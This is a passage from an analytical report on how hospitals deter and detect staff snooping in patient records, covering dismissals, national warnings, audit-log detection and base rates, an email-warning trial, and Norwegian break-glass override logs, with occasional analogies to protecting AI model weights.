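| Survivors | First | 164 | 81 | 61 | 22 |
| Dead victims | Later | 50 | 8 | 5 | 37 |
| Survivors | Later | 542 | – | – | 542 |

Most of the 542 may turn out to be innocent, because the survivors continued to receive treatment and many people had reason to open their files. Some people may also appear in more than one row. But the later audits show that even a hospital under scrutiny from a public inquiry could overlook dozens of people who had opened three patients' records.

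The first penalties came in May 2026, almost three years after the attacks. Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust announced 11 dismissals, 12 final written warnings and two first written warnings, all over the dead victims' records, in *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations*. It had investigated doctors, nurses and clerical staff, among others. More than half of the 25 people it punished kept their jobs. Eight others had left before their hearings, so the trust could no longer dismiss them, but it planned to hear their cases without them if necessary.

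One News Page's *More NHS staff sacked over attacks victims' records* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the trust dismissed more staff over the victims' records and said it would bring in a new system to protect records.

After the discovery, the trust checked the victims' records every fortnight, and by July 2025 it had found no further improper access. This seems to favour deterrence, because by then everyone at the hospital knew that investigators were reading the logs of those files. But the attacks were also two years old, so curiosity had probably faded, and the checks may have missed some accesses, as the first audits had.

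When the Nottingham trust compared itself with others, the early replies suggested that it had more data breaches than its peers. Nearly 50 staff at a Liverpool trust also faced discipline, for opening the records of victims of the 2024 Southport attack, according to HSJ's *Nearly 50 staff at Liverpool trust disciplined for accessing victims' care records*. That trust reported the matter to the ICO in August 2024, within about a month of the attack, so discovery doesn't have to be slow.

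### The warnings of 2026 and Noah Woods's records

Jim Mackey, the chief executive of NHS England, responded to these cases by launching a national campaign on 8 July 2026 with the slogan "Don't let curiosity kill your career". The campaign page, NHS England's *Accessing Patient Data* (2026), states that the campaign aims to make sure staff understand the legal and professional consequences.

Mackey's letter to trusts, NHS England's *Preventing unlawful access to patient records*, listed disciplinary action, dismissal, referral to a regulator and criminal prosecution as possible penalties. It did not mention prison, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS Warns Staff Over Unauthorized Access to Patient Data* reported that staff could face time in jail. Mackey also asked trusts to put the message on posters and screensavers, which would at least bring the threat closer to when someone opens a record.

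Mackey's letter threatened severe penalties but did not make them certain. SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026) said that hospitals would report offenders to the ICO and the police, but the letter required hospitals only to consider doing so. An employee who read it closely would learn that prosecution was possible but depended on their managers and then on a regulator or the police.

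The campaign also worried some people who had done nothing wrong. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, asked NHS England to clarify when doctors may look up a patient, and updated guidance appeared in August. Pye (2026), in *Doctors given new guidance on how to lawfully access health records*, reported that it explicitly permits access for "legitimate and appropriate work purposes". Penalties can therefore harm honest workers if the offence is vaguely defined. For example, a doctor who is afraid to follow up a former patient may miss a chance to learn from a mistake.

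Three-year-old Noah Woods disappeared from a playground in the Suffolk village of Brantham on 15 September (Hartung, *Ti sundhedsansatte suspenderet i England*, 2026). He died, and his inquest took place in the week before 27 September (LADbible, *NHS issues response after 10 staff removed from duty*, 2026).

Meanwhile Mackey had toughened the policy. Bennett (2026), in *Jim Mackey orders Nhs suspension for suspected snooping, 205 trusts warned*, reported on 25 September that trusts must now immediately suspend staff suspected of snooping and cut off their access to computer systems during the investigation. Manga (2026), in *NHS Staff who Snoop on Patient Records face Immediate Suspension*, described the order as part of a "zero-tolerance" crackdown.

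Two days later, it became public that the East Suffolk and North Essex trust had suspended ten employees or removed them from duty over access to Noah's records, as The News International's *Ten NHS staff suspended after unauthorised access to medical records* (2026) reported. It seems very likely that the news of his disappearance drew them to his file, which would mean they opened it more than nine weeks after the July campaign began. But they probably opened it before the September order, because the suspensions became public only two days after the order did. The case is therefore evidence against the July warning's effectiveness, but it hardly tests the order to suspend people at once.

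This is limited evidence even about July. The ten were suspects when the trust removed them, and at Nottingham most of the people who had opened the dead victims' records turned out to have no case to answer. The difference between ten people in Suffolk and 39 in Nottingham also doesn't show that the campaign cut snooping by three-quarters. The hospitals and patients are different, and the Nottingham staff had twenty months to look, compared with less than two weeks for the ten in Suffolk.

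The response had clearly become faster. Staff in Suffolk lost their access within twelve days of the boy's disappearance, whereas the first announced dismissals in Nottingham took 35 months. A quick suspension also stops a suspect from opening more records in the time before any dismissal. But it affects innocent people too. If Nottingham had suspended all 98 people on its first list, it would have sent home at least 59 who had no case to answer. The number of innocent people affected by the new rule will depend on how much evidence a trust needs before it suspects someone.

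### Snooping after dismissals at American hospitals

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) punished hospital staff for snooping in patient records and then caught others doing the same. After the singer Britney Spears gave birth at a UCLA hospital in September 2005, UCLA caught several employees looking at her records and fired some of them. Spears returned as a psychiatric patient in January 2008. That March, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that UCLA was moving to fire at least 13 employees for reading her records and had suspended at least six more.

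Between those two episodes, another UCLA employee looked up the actress Farrah Fawcett's cancer treatment and sold details to a tabloid newspaper. She later pleaded guilty to a federal crime. In 2011 UCLA's health system paid the US government $865,500 to settle complaints that employees had repeatedly looked at patients' records without a valid reason.

Snooping at UCLA continued after the first dismissals, though the dismissals may have reduced it. Some of the people who looked at records in 2008 may never have heard about the earlier cases. A large hospital hires new people every year, so it would have to keep telling staff about past dismissals for them to remain a deterrent.

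Another UCLA case is closer to AI companies' worry about departing engineers. In 2003 UCLA notified a researcher at its medical school that it intended to dismiss him, for reasons unrelated to patient records. That night he read the records of his supervisor and some colleagues. Over about three weeks he opened patient records 323 times, and many of the records belonged to celebrities. In 2010 a court sentenced him to four months in prison. He was already losing his job, so the threat of dismissal could not deter him, and his access still worked.

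In January 2019 the actor Jussie Smollett went to Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago after reporting that he had been attacked. Within weeks, local news outlets reported that the hospital had fired dozens of employees over his records, and some put the number at 50 or more. The hospital declined to discuss the dismissals. One of the nurses denied opening the file and told reporters that she had only scrolled past Smollett's name. The episode shows that a decade of publicity about UCLA had not persuaded everyone at another famous American hospital to stay out of a celebrity's file, but a single episode can't show whether snooping recurred at Northwestern after the dismissals.

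### Why people look and who finds out

The National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, advises the English health service on confidentiality. On 30 November 2026 she published a study of why staff open records improperly. Her team held interviews and workshops with Caldicott Guardians, the senior people responsible for patient confidentiality in each organisation, and with the staff who manage information rules and investigate breaches.

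In the National Data Guardian's *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026), Byrne names curiosity, concern and malign intent as possible motives. A nurse worried about a sick relative may not feel like an offender, whereas someone looking for an ex-partner's address knows they are doing wrong. The same threat probably wouldn't deter both equally well. Byrne's evidence on motives came from people who deal with snoopers, however, so it is second-hand and can't settle what an offender believed about the rules or the chance of getting caught.

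Byrne blames improper access to records on a mixture of behaviour, workplace culture and technology, rather than on a few "bad apples". She also doubts that one response can suit every kind of improper access.

Her findings about enforcement are the most useful for judging deterrence. Contributors described hospitals that had software to flag suspicious access but lacked the staff to check the alerts. Elsewhere, a breach came to light only because a patient complained or a colleague noticed something. Information teams and human resources departments often had different priorities, which affected what happened to the offender. In the simple model of deterrence, p was low at several points, and a harsher national policy would not raise it unless hospitals also hired people to follow up the alerts.

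Discovery can also take years. In September 2026 a Bristol NHS trust was investigating staff over access to the records of Oliver McGowan, a teenager who died in 2016. *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager's records* (Dean, 2026) reported that at least five people may have looked at the records since his death. Some of these people no longer worked at the trust.

National statistics don't show how often snooping happens, because hospitals don't report every incident. The ICO received over 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations in 2026 up to mid-November, according to its *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026), and its chief executive wrote to more than 200 health leaders asking for a personal assurance that their safeguards work. CLCH, a community health trust in London, recorded 397 incidents of inappropriate access or disclosure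 over three years and reported six of them to the ICO. Most of the 397 may not have been snooping, since disclosures may include letters sent to the wrong address. Even so, a small change in what hospitals choose to report could affect the national count more than any change in staff behaviour.

UKCGC's *Initial survey findings* reported that 12 percent of the Caldicott Guardians surveyed had responded to an incident related to inappropriate access in the past year. Many of the other 88 percent may have had incidents they never found out about. Given what Byrne heard about unchecked alerts, this is at least as likely as there having been no incidents where they work.

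Byrne deliberately made no recommendations, but Michael Harvey, the privacy commissioner of British Columbia, Canada, made nine after a similar case. OIPC's *Information and Privacy Commissioner confirms health authority updates following snooping incidents* (2026) reports that 36 healthcare workers were responsible for 71 snooping incidents connected with the Lapu Lapu Day festival, where a driver killed 11 people in 2025. Harvey asked for faster alerts, tighter access controls, and discipline strong enough to deter snooping.

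He also wants a law requiring employers to tell the relevant professional body whenever they suspend or dismiss someone for a privacy violation, as Ontario already does. That would make it harder for an offender to start elsewhere with a clean record. AI companies have no such body to tell, so an engineer who resigns before a hearing may be able to keep the matter from the next employer.

### The people who didn't look

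All these cases involve people whom a hospital caught. Nobody counted the employees who thought about opening a file but decided not to because of the penalty, so it is impossible to say how well the threat worked.

The number of staff a hospital punishes doesn't show how many others the threat of punishment deterred. Suppose the 25 people Nottingham had punished by May 2026 were the only ones who looked at the dead victims' records improperly. If 250 employees would have looked had there been no penalty, the threat stopped 225 of them, or 90 percent. If only 30 would have looked, it stopped five, or 17 percent.

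The cases that reach the newspapers are also unusual. Hospitals searched these logs because the patients were famous or their families asked questions, and such patients attract far more curiosity than most. These cases may therefore make penalties look weaker than they usually are. They may also leave out a good deal of everyday snooping that penalties fail to prevent, because a nurse who looks up a neighbour is much less likely to face an audit.

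The cases show that the prospect of losing a career is not enough to keep every professional away from forbidden information. Doctors and nurses opened these records with little to gain beyond curiosity. But the cases provide little evidence of how people would behave if they faced the same penalties and expected to get caught, because these staff may not have expected anyone to notice. At Nottingham that would have been a reasonable belief, since the search began only after a solicitor's letter.

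A threat that stops 90 percent of would-be snoopers is a considerable success for a hospital, because each person it stops means one fewer intrusion on a patient. The remaining 10 percent matter far more to an AI developer guarding its weights. If ten employees would otherwise steal a model and the threat of prison stops nine, the developer still loses the whole model to the tenth.

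## What audits and prompt warnings changed in hospitals

Nottingham searched its logs only after a solicitor's letter, but many hospitals check theirs routinely. These checks can reduce snooping only if reviewers find the improper accesses among a huge number of proper ones, and if the people they catch then stop. Researchers have written a good deal about finding improper accesses, but the evidence on whether people stop comes mainly from one trial at one hospital.

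### How hospitals search their logs

Each row of the access log at the University of Michigan Health System gave the time, the employee, the patient and a code for the action, such as viewing lab reports, according to Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*. American certification rules for health record software, in *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information*, require logging to be on by default and forbid software that can change or delete the entries. HIPAA also requires hospitals to review their logs regularly, but the wording quoted in Bluesight's *Illuminating a Black Box in Healthcare* leaves the method to the hospital.

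The simplest method is for a reviewer to pick accesses at random and ask whether each employee had a reason to look. This is slow. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) reports that security officers can generally examine no more than a few hundred cases per review period. Michigan's log grew by about 4.5 million accesses in a week. If one access in 10,000 is improper, a random sample of 300 will contain no improper accesses 97 percent of the time. However, nobody can avoid random sampling by learning the rules.

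Under fixed rules, reviewers check accesses that look suspicious from the start. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that links personnel records to the access log and flags employees who opened the record of a colleague, relative, neighbour or famous patient.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, counted the alerts that four rules raised at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville over 56 working days in 2017. The rules flagged an access when the employee and the patient shared a surname or an address, lived within half a mile of each other, or worked in the same department. Each day, staff made about 192,000 distinct accesses and the rules raised about 461 alerts, or roughly one for every 400 accesses. A shared surname played a part in 280 of the daily alerts. Many of those must be coincidences, since staff with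 common surnames will treat patients who share them, and Yan and colleagues say the vast majority of alerts are false.

Some false alerts are easy to clear. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) examined 8 million accesses from one week and found that five simple clinical reasons could explain between 16 and 43 percent of the flagged ones. That is a minimum, so not all of the other flagged accesses were snooping. Rules that flag a shared surname or address also miss a lot of snooping, such as when a stranger reads a murder victim's file, and they miss most friends and former partners.

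Fabbri and LeFevre built a system that searches the hospital's other data for a reason for each access, and leaves reviewers with the accesses it can't explain. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why Dr Dave opened her record. They tried the system on the Michigan log, which covered 12,000 employees and 124,000 patients. Four simple reasons explained 90 percent of accesses: an appointment with the employee, a visit, a document the employee had written, or an earlier access by the same employee to the same record.

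The last reason mattered most. Fabbri and LeFevre found that appointments, visits and documents explained about 11 percent of the times an employee opened a given patient's record for the first time, partly because appointments list the doctor but not the nurses. So they had the system infer who works together from which employees open the same patients' records, and accept an access if a close colleague was treating the patient. With this reason added, the system explained over 94 percent of all accesses on the test day.

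At Michigan's volume, the unexplained 6 percent would still come to as many as 270,000 accesses a week. The explained accesses aren't all innocent either. When a snooper returns to a record, the system counts the first access as an explanation for the second. It also counts a nurse's access to a celebrity's file as explained if a colleague on the ward is treating the celebrity, even if the nurse was only curious. Fabbri and LeFevre checked for wrong explanations by adding fake accesses that paired employees and patients at random, and their system explained few of these. But real snoopers often choose people they have some connection to, which makes a false explanation more likely.

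Statistical detection learns from past cases. Menon and colleagues adapted a technique that websites use to predict how much a customer will like a product. Their version predicts how suspicious it is for a particular employee to open a particular patient's record. It relies partly on the history of both, because a patient whose record has attracted snoopers before may attract more.

Menon and colleagues had logs of 34.1 million accesses from two Boston hospitals over six months of 2009. Security experts had labelled 1,504 of these accesses as violations or safe. About one in eight was a violation, which gave the method roughly 188 known violations to learn from. The method did better than earlier ones, but the labelled accesses did not represent the full log well. The experts had picked suspicious employees and then sampled their accesses, so every employee in the labelled data had either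 only violations or none. A system that knew who the employees were could have scored perfectly by memorising their names. Menon and colleagues therefore had to remove individual identities from the hospital test, although using them was the main point of their method.

Good labels for normal and suspicious behaviour are scarce throughout this research. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) reviewed 18 detection studies in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, and only eight reported how they had established which behaviour was normal or suspicious. Tests on real audit logs are still rare, according to *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*.

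### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alerts when misuse is rare. Suppose staff open records 1,000,000 times a day and 100 of these accesses are improper. A detector that catches 90 percent of the improper accesses and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would raise 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones each day.

- Real alerts: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- False alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
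- All alerts: 10,089

Only one alert in 112 is real. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen alerts a day, they will reach about three of the 90 real ones. An improper access then has a 2.7 percent chance of being reviewed by a person. That is close to the 2 percent chance of punishment in the worked example of Becker's model and far below the 30 percent at which Paternoster thought people begin to take a risk seriously.

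This detector is also 99 percent accurate, meaning it classifies 99 percent of accesses correctly, but a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99 percent accurate. *Securing electronic health records against insider threats* reports 99 percent accuracy for a system tested on data from a British hospital. To judge such a system, a hospital needs to know how many alerts a day it would raise on the hospital's full log, and how many of them would be real.

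The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes. The detector catches 90 percent of improper accesses in every row.

| Change | Accesses checked | Improper ones among them | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Real alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Fewer false alarms | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 1,090 | 90 | 8.3% |
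| Fewer accesses | 100,000 | 100 | 1% | 1,089 | 90 | 8.3% |
| Targeted rules | 5,000 | 40 | 1% | 86 | 36 | 42% |
| Less misuse | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1% | 10,009 | 9 | 0.09% |

Targeted rules help the most. Here the hospital runs the detector only on 5,000 accesses that match a rule, such as a shared address, and 40 of the 100 improper accesses are among them. The detector produces 86 alerts, which two people could check in a day or two, and nearly half would be real. However, the detector never checks the other 60 improper accesses. Nottingham's first search, which began with three known victims, was similarly targeted and had a broadly similar success rate.

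Cutting the number of accesses tenfold reduces false alarms as much as cutting the detector's false-alarm rate tenfold. A hospital can't easily do this because its staff need the records. Restricting access is much easier for files that few people have reason to open, such as an AI developer's model weights. With 1,000 accesses a day, false alarms would drop to about ten a day.

The last row shows a discouraging problem for anyone running a successful programme. If warnings and penalties eliminate nine-tenths of the snooping, reviewers still get about 10,000 alerts a day, of which only nine are real. They might understandably stop looking carefully. Some English hospitals had already told Byrne that they owned such software but lacked the staff to check its alerts.

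The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows the true rate of snooping at any large hospital, but the rate matters a great deal when judging published results. Yeng and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated log of 281,886 entries, of which 1,145 were malicious, or about one in 246. At that rate, about 27 percent of the example detector's alerts would be real, compared with 0.9 percent at one in 10,000. With their best methods, 99.8 percent of alerts were real. But their simulated attackers had taken over an employee's account and opened more records than ordinary staff do, which is very different from a nurse opening one neighbour's file.

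### The trial of warning emails

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) provides the best evidence on how people react when a hospital catches them. Between 1 January and 31 July 2018, the monitoring system at a large American academic medical centre flagged 444 employees for opening, without permission, the records of patients they weren't treating. All were professional medical staff, and reviewers later verified that the accesses were breaches.

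The hospital emailed 219 of these employees on the night of the access and sent nothing to the other 225. The system then recorded whether each employee did it again before the end of July.

| | Emailed the same night | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who offended again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |
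| Repeat accesses to another patient's record | 0 | 13 |

The email reduced the share of repeat offenders by 95 percent. Counting the first offence, employees in the email group averaged 1.02 improper accesses, compared with 2.45 in the other group. The difference of 1.43 had a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.85, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

To keep the comparison clean, the hospital disciplined nobody during the trial and dealt with all the offenders afterwards. Both groups worked under the same disciplinary policy, so a harsher penalty can't explain the difference between them. Only one group knew the hospital had seen what they did. In Becker's terms, the email raised those employees' perceived p and left S unchanged, so this is some of the best workplace evidence that certainty matters.

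A sample of the email in the trial's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, named the patient and the date, said the privacy office was investigating a potential breach, and demanded answers to its questions within five days. Anyone who received it would probably expect a penalty. The email therefore threatened employees as well as telling them they had been seen, even though the hospital had put off carrying out the threat.

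The email may also have taught some people the rule. The hospital forbids staff to open the records of relatives, friends and colleagues without prior written authorisation, but an employee who checked their mother's test results may have thought it was allowed. Someone who made that mistake only needs to be told once. The trial can't separate people who learned the rule from those who already knew it and became afraid. It also can't show that sending the email quickly mattered, because nobody got the same email a month later.

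Of the 326 repeat accesses in the group without emails, 313 were to the record the employee had already opened, and 88 of the 326 came within ten days of the first offence. This looks like people following one patient's progress, perhaps a relative or a colleague in the hospital, over several visits. The email interrupted those visits, which is worth doing because each one is another intrusion, but that is different from stopping an employee from snooping in general.

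Only 13 repeat accesses involved a new patient. All were by people who got no email, and one person could have made all 13. With so few cases to compare against, the trial shows very little about whether an email keeps someone out of other patients' files.

The 313 accesses are also a problem for Fabbri and LeFevre's method, because a system that accepts an earlier access as the explanation for a later one would not have flagged any of them.

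### Weaknesses of the trial

The trial took place at a single academic medical centre. It included only employees the monitoring system had already caught, which left out anyone who knew how to avoid it. An employee who responded to the email by getting better at hiding repeat offences would also have counted as a success, because the system recorded only the offences it could detect.

MedPath lists Protenus, whose business is monitoring access to patient records, as the trial's lead sponsor. Nick Culbertson, one of the three authors, was the company's chief executive and co-founder, according to its page, Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article*. Protenus therefore stood to gain from a finding that monitoring and prompt emails work. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the work.

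The paper calls itself a "nonrandomized controlled trial" but says the 219 employees were "randomly selected", and the registry entry calls the trial randomised. Without random selection, the hospital might have emailed people who were already less likely to offend again. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference between 4 repeat offenders in one group and 90 in the other, so the email probably had a large effect either way, though the exact figure of 95 percent is less reliable.

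Other details suggest careless preparation. The description of the statistics includes an unrelated sentence about comparing Medicaid costs between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, presumably from another paper. The registry entry defines the outcome as repeat offences within 12 weeks, but the paper counts repeat offences up to the end of July, including 56 repeat accesses more than 90 days after the first. The entry also describes the trial in the past tense and gives the target recruitment as 444, exactly the number of people the system caught. Someone evidently wrote the entry after the trial ended, so it can't show that the researchers chose their outcome in advance.

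No replication seems to have been published, although any hospital with monitoring software could repeat the trial cheaply. A better version could add one group that gets a delayed email and another that gets a reminder of the rules with no mention of an investigation.

The closest thing to a check on the snooping result is a trial of phishing training. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an eight-month randomised experiment with 19,500 hospital employees, in which two kinds of training did little to protect against fake emails that try to steal personal information. The two results don't conflict, because snooping is deliberate and falling for a scam is not. But the San Diego result makes it unsafe to assume that hospital staff change their behaviour whenever the security department writes to them, although an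 email about a particular patient on a particular date, with a demand for a reply, is much more personal than a training course.

### Before the first look

An audit can prevent only repeat offences. All 444 employees had already read a record they had no right to read before the hospital could email them. The 225 who received no email made 551 improper accesses, including their first offences. Even if emails had stopped all of them from reoffending, 225 of those accesses would still have happened.

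That is tolerable when most of the harm comes from repeated misuse, but much less so when a single incident is enough, such as leaking a celebrity's diagnosis to a tabloid or stealing a complete copy of a model's weights.

Audits might also prevent first offences, if staff hear that the hospital catches offenders. The trial couldn't test this because it included only people who had already offended. Researchers would have to introduce the emails in only some departments or hospitals and compare the number of first offences with the rest.

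In 2018 Vanderbilt began showing a pop-up warning to anyone who tried to open the record of a celebrity or other person of interest. The user has to give a reason before continuing and knows that the hospital may audit the access. Yan and colleagues found from three months of alert logs that users who saw a warning turned back 18.6 percent of the time. Because real misuse is so rare, they treat these users as honest employees whom the warning scared away from their work. Some may instead have been snoopers who changed their minds, and the logs alone can't distinguish the two groups.

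Yan and colleagues also worked out how a hospital could use such warnings to make a small number of audits go further. In their model, a snooper who opens the record of someone with the same surname gains 400 if nobody audits the access and loses 2,000 if somebody does. If q is the chance of an audit, a rational snooper turns back when

q × 2,000 ≥ (1 − q) × 400,

which means when q is at least one in six.

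In a simplified case, a hospital has 461 alerts a day, all of this kind, and enough reviewers to audit 50 of them. If the audits are spread evenly, each access has about an 11 percent chance of being audited, and the snooper goes ahead. If the system instead shows a warning on 300 randomly chosen alerts and the reviewers take all 50 audits from those, anyone who sees the warning faces a one-in-six chance of being audited and turns back. The snooper gets through only the 35 percent of the time when no warning appears, so the hospital stops about two-thirds of these first looks without hiring anyone.

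The model's payoffs are estimates based on an expert's advice. It also assumes that the snooper is perfectly rational and knows the odds, which is a strong assumption about a tired nurse acting out of curiosity. The warnings would also affect honest users. Nearly all of the 300 daily warnings would go to people with a proper reason to look, and if 18.6 percent of them turned back, about 56 would abandon their task every day.

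A hospital could go further and let the detector refuse access outright, which would stop some snoopers on their first attempt, regardless of how likely they thought they were to be caught. But the detector in the base-rate example would refuse 9,999 proper requests a day to block 90 improper ones.

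## What happened when hospitals restricted access

Hospitals refuse some requests for records based on fixed rules about who needs a record, rather than a detector's guess about who is snooping. These rules cause trouble when they don't match how people work. Logs from Norwegian hospitals show how often that happens, because the software recorded each time an employee had to get round a rule.

### How the software decides who may open a record

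In most record systems, an administrator starts by attaching permissions to roles, such as ward nurse or receptionist, and then gives each employee one or more roles. This saves the administrator from setting permissions for thousands of people one at a time. Ferraiolo and Kuhn introduced the method in 1992, according to *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access control.

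However, a role depends on the employee's job, not the patient. A surgical nurse needs the records of patients on the ward today but has no reason to open those of patients who went home last month. A role that covers everyone the department has ever treated gives the nurse far too much access, but one that covers only current patients gives too little as soon as a patient moves to another ward and a colleague there phones with a question.

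Since 2001, Norway has required hospitals to base access to patient records on decisions about care. Hystad quotes an example from the national standard, in which a surgeon operates on a patient and records a decision to see him again in a year, along with the information the follow-up will require. A year later, a different doctor opens the record to prepare for the appointment. The software finds the follow-up decision, checks that the doctor's role covers that kind of task, and shows the information the surgeon listed. It also logs that the doctor opened the record for the follow-up.

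In DIPS, the record system that most Norwegian hospital regions use, employees automatically get access to a patient's record in sixteen situations, including when the patient has a bed in the employee's department, has an outpatient appointment there or is on the operating list.

Norwegian patients can ask the hospital to close all or part of their record to particular employees or to everyone. At the hospital trust Hystad studied, staff on general wards also couldn't open psychiatric notes. This caused problems when a psychiatric ward referred a patient for physical treatment, because the receiving doctor could open the referral but not the notes attached to it. Psychiatric staff got around this by sending the notes separately, which worked as long as they remembered.

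Access rules can't cover every need, so most systems let users override a refusal. The user gives a reason, the record opens, and the software logs the event for later review. Hospitals often call this "breaking the glass". Norwegian systems have an emergency override for saving a patient and a routine override for lawful work that the rules don't cover. The emergency override usually requires a password and a written explanation, and may open only part of the record for a limited time. For a routine override in DIPS, the user picks a reason from a list.

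### Why hospitals are reluctant to block

When it is unclear whether someone should have access, hospitals grant it, whereas engineers who design railway signals or control systems for nuclear plants usually have the system refuse. The Norwegian researcher Lillian Rostad explains in a doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), that hospitals do this because care is unpredictable and, in a crisis, a clinician's need for information takes precedence over privacy.

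A doctor who is wrongly refused access to a patient's record could miss an allergy before prescribing a drug. Yeng and colleagues warn that blocking legitimate access can make patients worse or kill them. Shehmar argued to the Nottingham inquiry that any new lock on records had to leave them readily available for planned and urgent care.

Blocking is even harder to justify because snooping is rare. If one request in 10,000 is improper and the hospital knows nothing else about a request, refusing it makes sense only if snooping does about 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, which is almost never true for a patient's record.

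### What tight access costs

Andresen and Aasland surveyed 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers in 2008. According to Hystad, 26.5 percent said that a lack of access prevented them from doing some of their tasks. In the same survey, 17.6 percent admitted having read a record at least once without a professional reason. The hospitals had therefore blocked some staff from records they needed and still let others read records they didn't need. Both figures are self-reported, and the one for snooping is probably too low.

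Faxvaag and colleagues asked Norwegian health workers how access control affected their use of electronic records. Of the 206 who worked in hospitals, 37 percent said they postponed documentation, and 25 percent said they didn't look at a patient's record before providing care. The second finding is more worrying, because a clinician who hasn't read the record may miss something that matters for treatment.

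The survey didn't establish which part of access control was to blame. Staff said that logging in took too long, and a hospital could speed up logins without giving more people access to records. The survey is therefore better evidence against making every access slow than against limiting who has access.

Leaving records open and relying on the log can also deter staff from reading records they need. At Oslo University Hospital, 14.7 percent of 264 staff agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they should have read for their work. In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 5.1 percent said this had happened to them at least once.

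### When overrides become routine

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on overrides. Staff used them so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions.

Rostad and Edsberg also concluded that nobody could feasibly audit the log for misuse, because it was enormous and many of the reasons in it were stock phrases or uninformative. A reviewer learns almost nothing from a reason such as "needed for work", since an honest employee and a snooper would both write it. The informative reasons were useful for finding ordinary tasks that the rules had overlooked.

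Rostad's later research, which Hystad summarises, covered eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff there used the routine override 54,096 times, or 17 percent of all the times they opened a record. They used the emergency override 67 times. Hystad gives this as 0.07 percent of all openings, but it works out to about 0.02 percent from the other two figures. Without the routine override, the software would have refused about 1,800 requests a day, most of which were presumably proper.

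Rostad recommended adding six reasons to the list that users chose from, all for situations the rules had missed. Staff needed records to handle referrals, see outpatients, answer questions from patients and relatives, pass information to another hospital, and send documents to insurers and lawyers. Sometimes a patient was on the ward but nobody had registered them correctly, so the software refused to let the staff treating them see their records.

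People who override a rule every day also stop thinking about it, which defeats the override's purpose of making them consider whether they should be looking. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, routine overrides accounted for about 15 percent of the documents staff opened. A third of the heaviest users didn't consciously choose a reason. When a researcher interviewed 17 frequent users, about half called the procedure irritating and the rest said you get used to it.

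Hystad collected newer figures from Sørlandet, a hospital trust in southern Norway with about 6,600 users. In October 2012 the trust changed from role-based access to access based on care decisions, which should have reduced the need for overrides. But the software couldn't be made to fit everyone's work, and staff complained that overriding it was cumbersome, so the trust gave them wider access than it had planned.

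Even after that, staff overrode the rules 33,577 times in August and September 2013, or about 550 times a day.

| Reason the user chose | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Question from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, lawyers or insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Question from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
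| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |
| All other reasons | 4,323 | 13% |

Most of the overrides were for paperwork and enquiries, and only one in 187 was for an emergency. The trust's 588 secretaries made about a third of the overrides, averaging about 20 each over the two months, while senior doctors averaged fewer than eight.

The Sørlandet figures don't show whether tying access to care decisions helped. Hystad doesn't say how many times staff opened records there in total, so nobody can compare Sørlandet's override rate with the 17 percent in central Norway. The reasons users selected may also be wrong. Staff on Hystad's panel said that the list often lacked a reason that matched what they were doing, and that users could pick the wrong one.

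### How routine overrides hide misuse

An override log is useful for catching misuse only while it is short enough to review. A snooper at Sørlandet who chose "quality assurance" would have been hidden among about 10,000 other entries. If a reviewer needed five minutes to check each override, checking one day's overrides would have taken about 46 hours. Checking only the emergency overrides, about three a day, would have taken 15 minutes.

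Norwegian hospitals often checked only the override log, because the full log was far too long to read. At Rikshospitalet, staff opened records more than a million times in October 2010. But checking only the overrides misses snooping by staff who don't need one, such as a nurse who opens the record of a patient on the same ward out of curiosity.

This gives hospitals two poor choices. They can keep limits that don't fit the work, but then honest staff fill the log with overrides, and a snooper can get in by giving the same reason as everyone else. Or they can loosen the limits to please their staff, as Sørlandet did, which gives more people standing access, meaning permission that is always on. Those people don't need an override to snoop, so their snooping never appears among the overrides.

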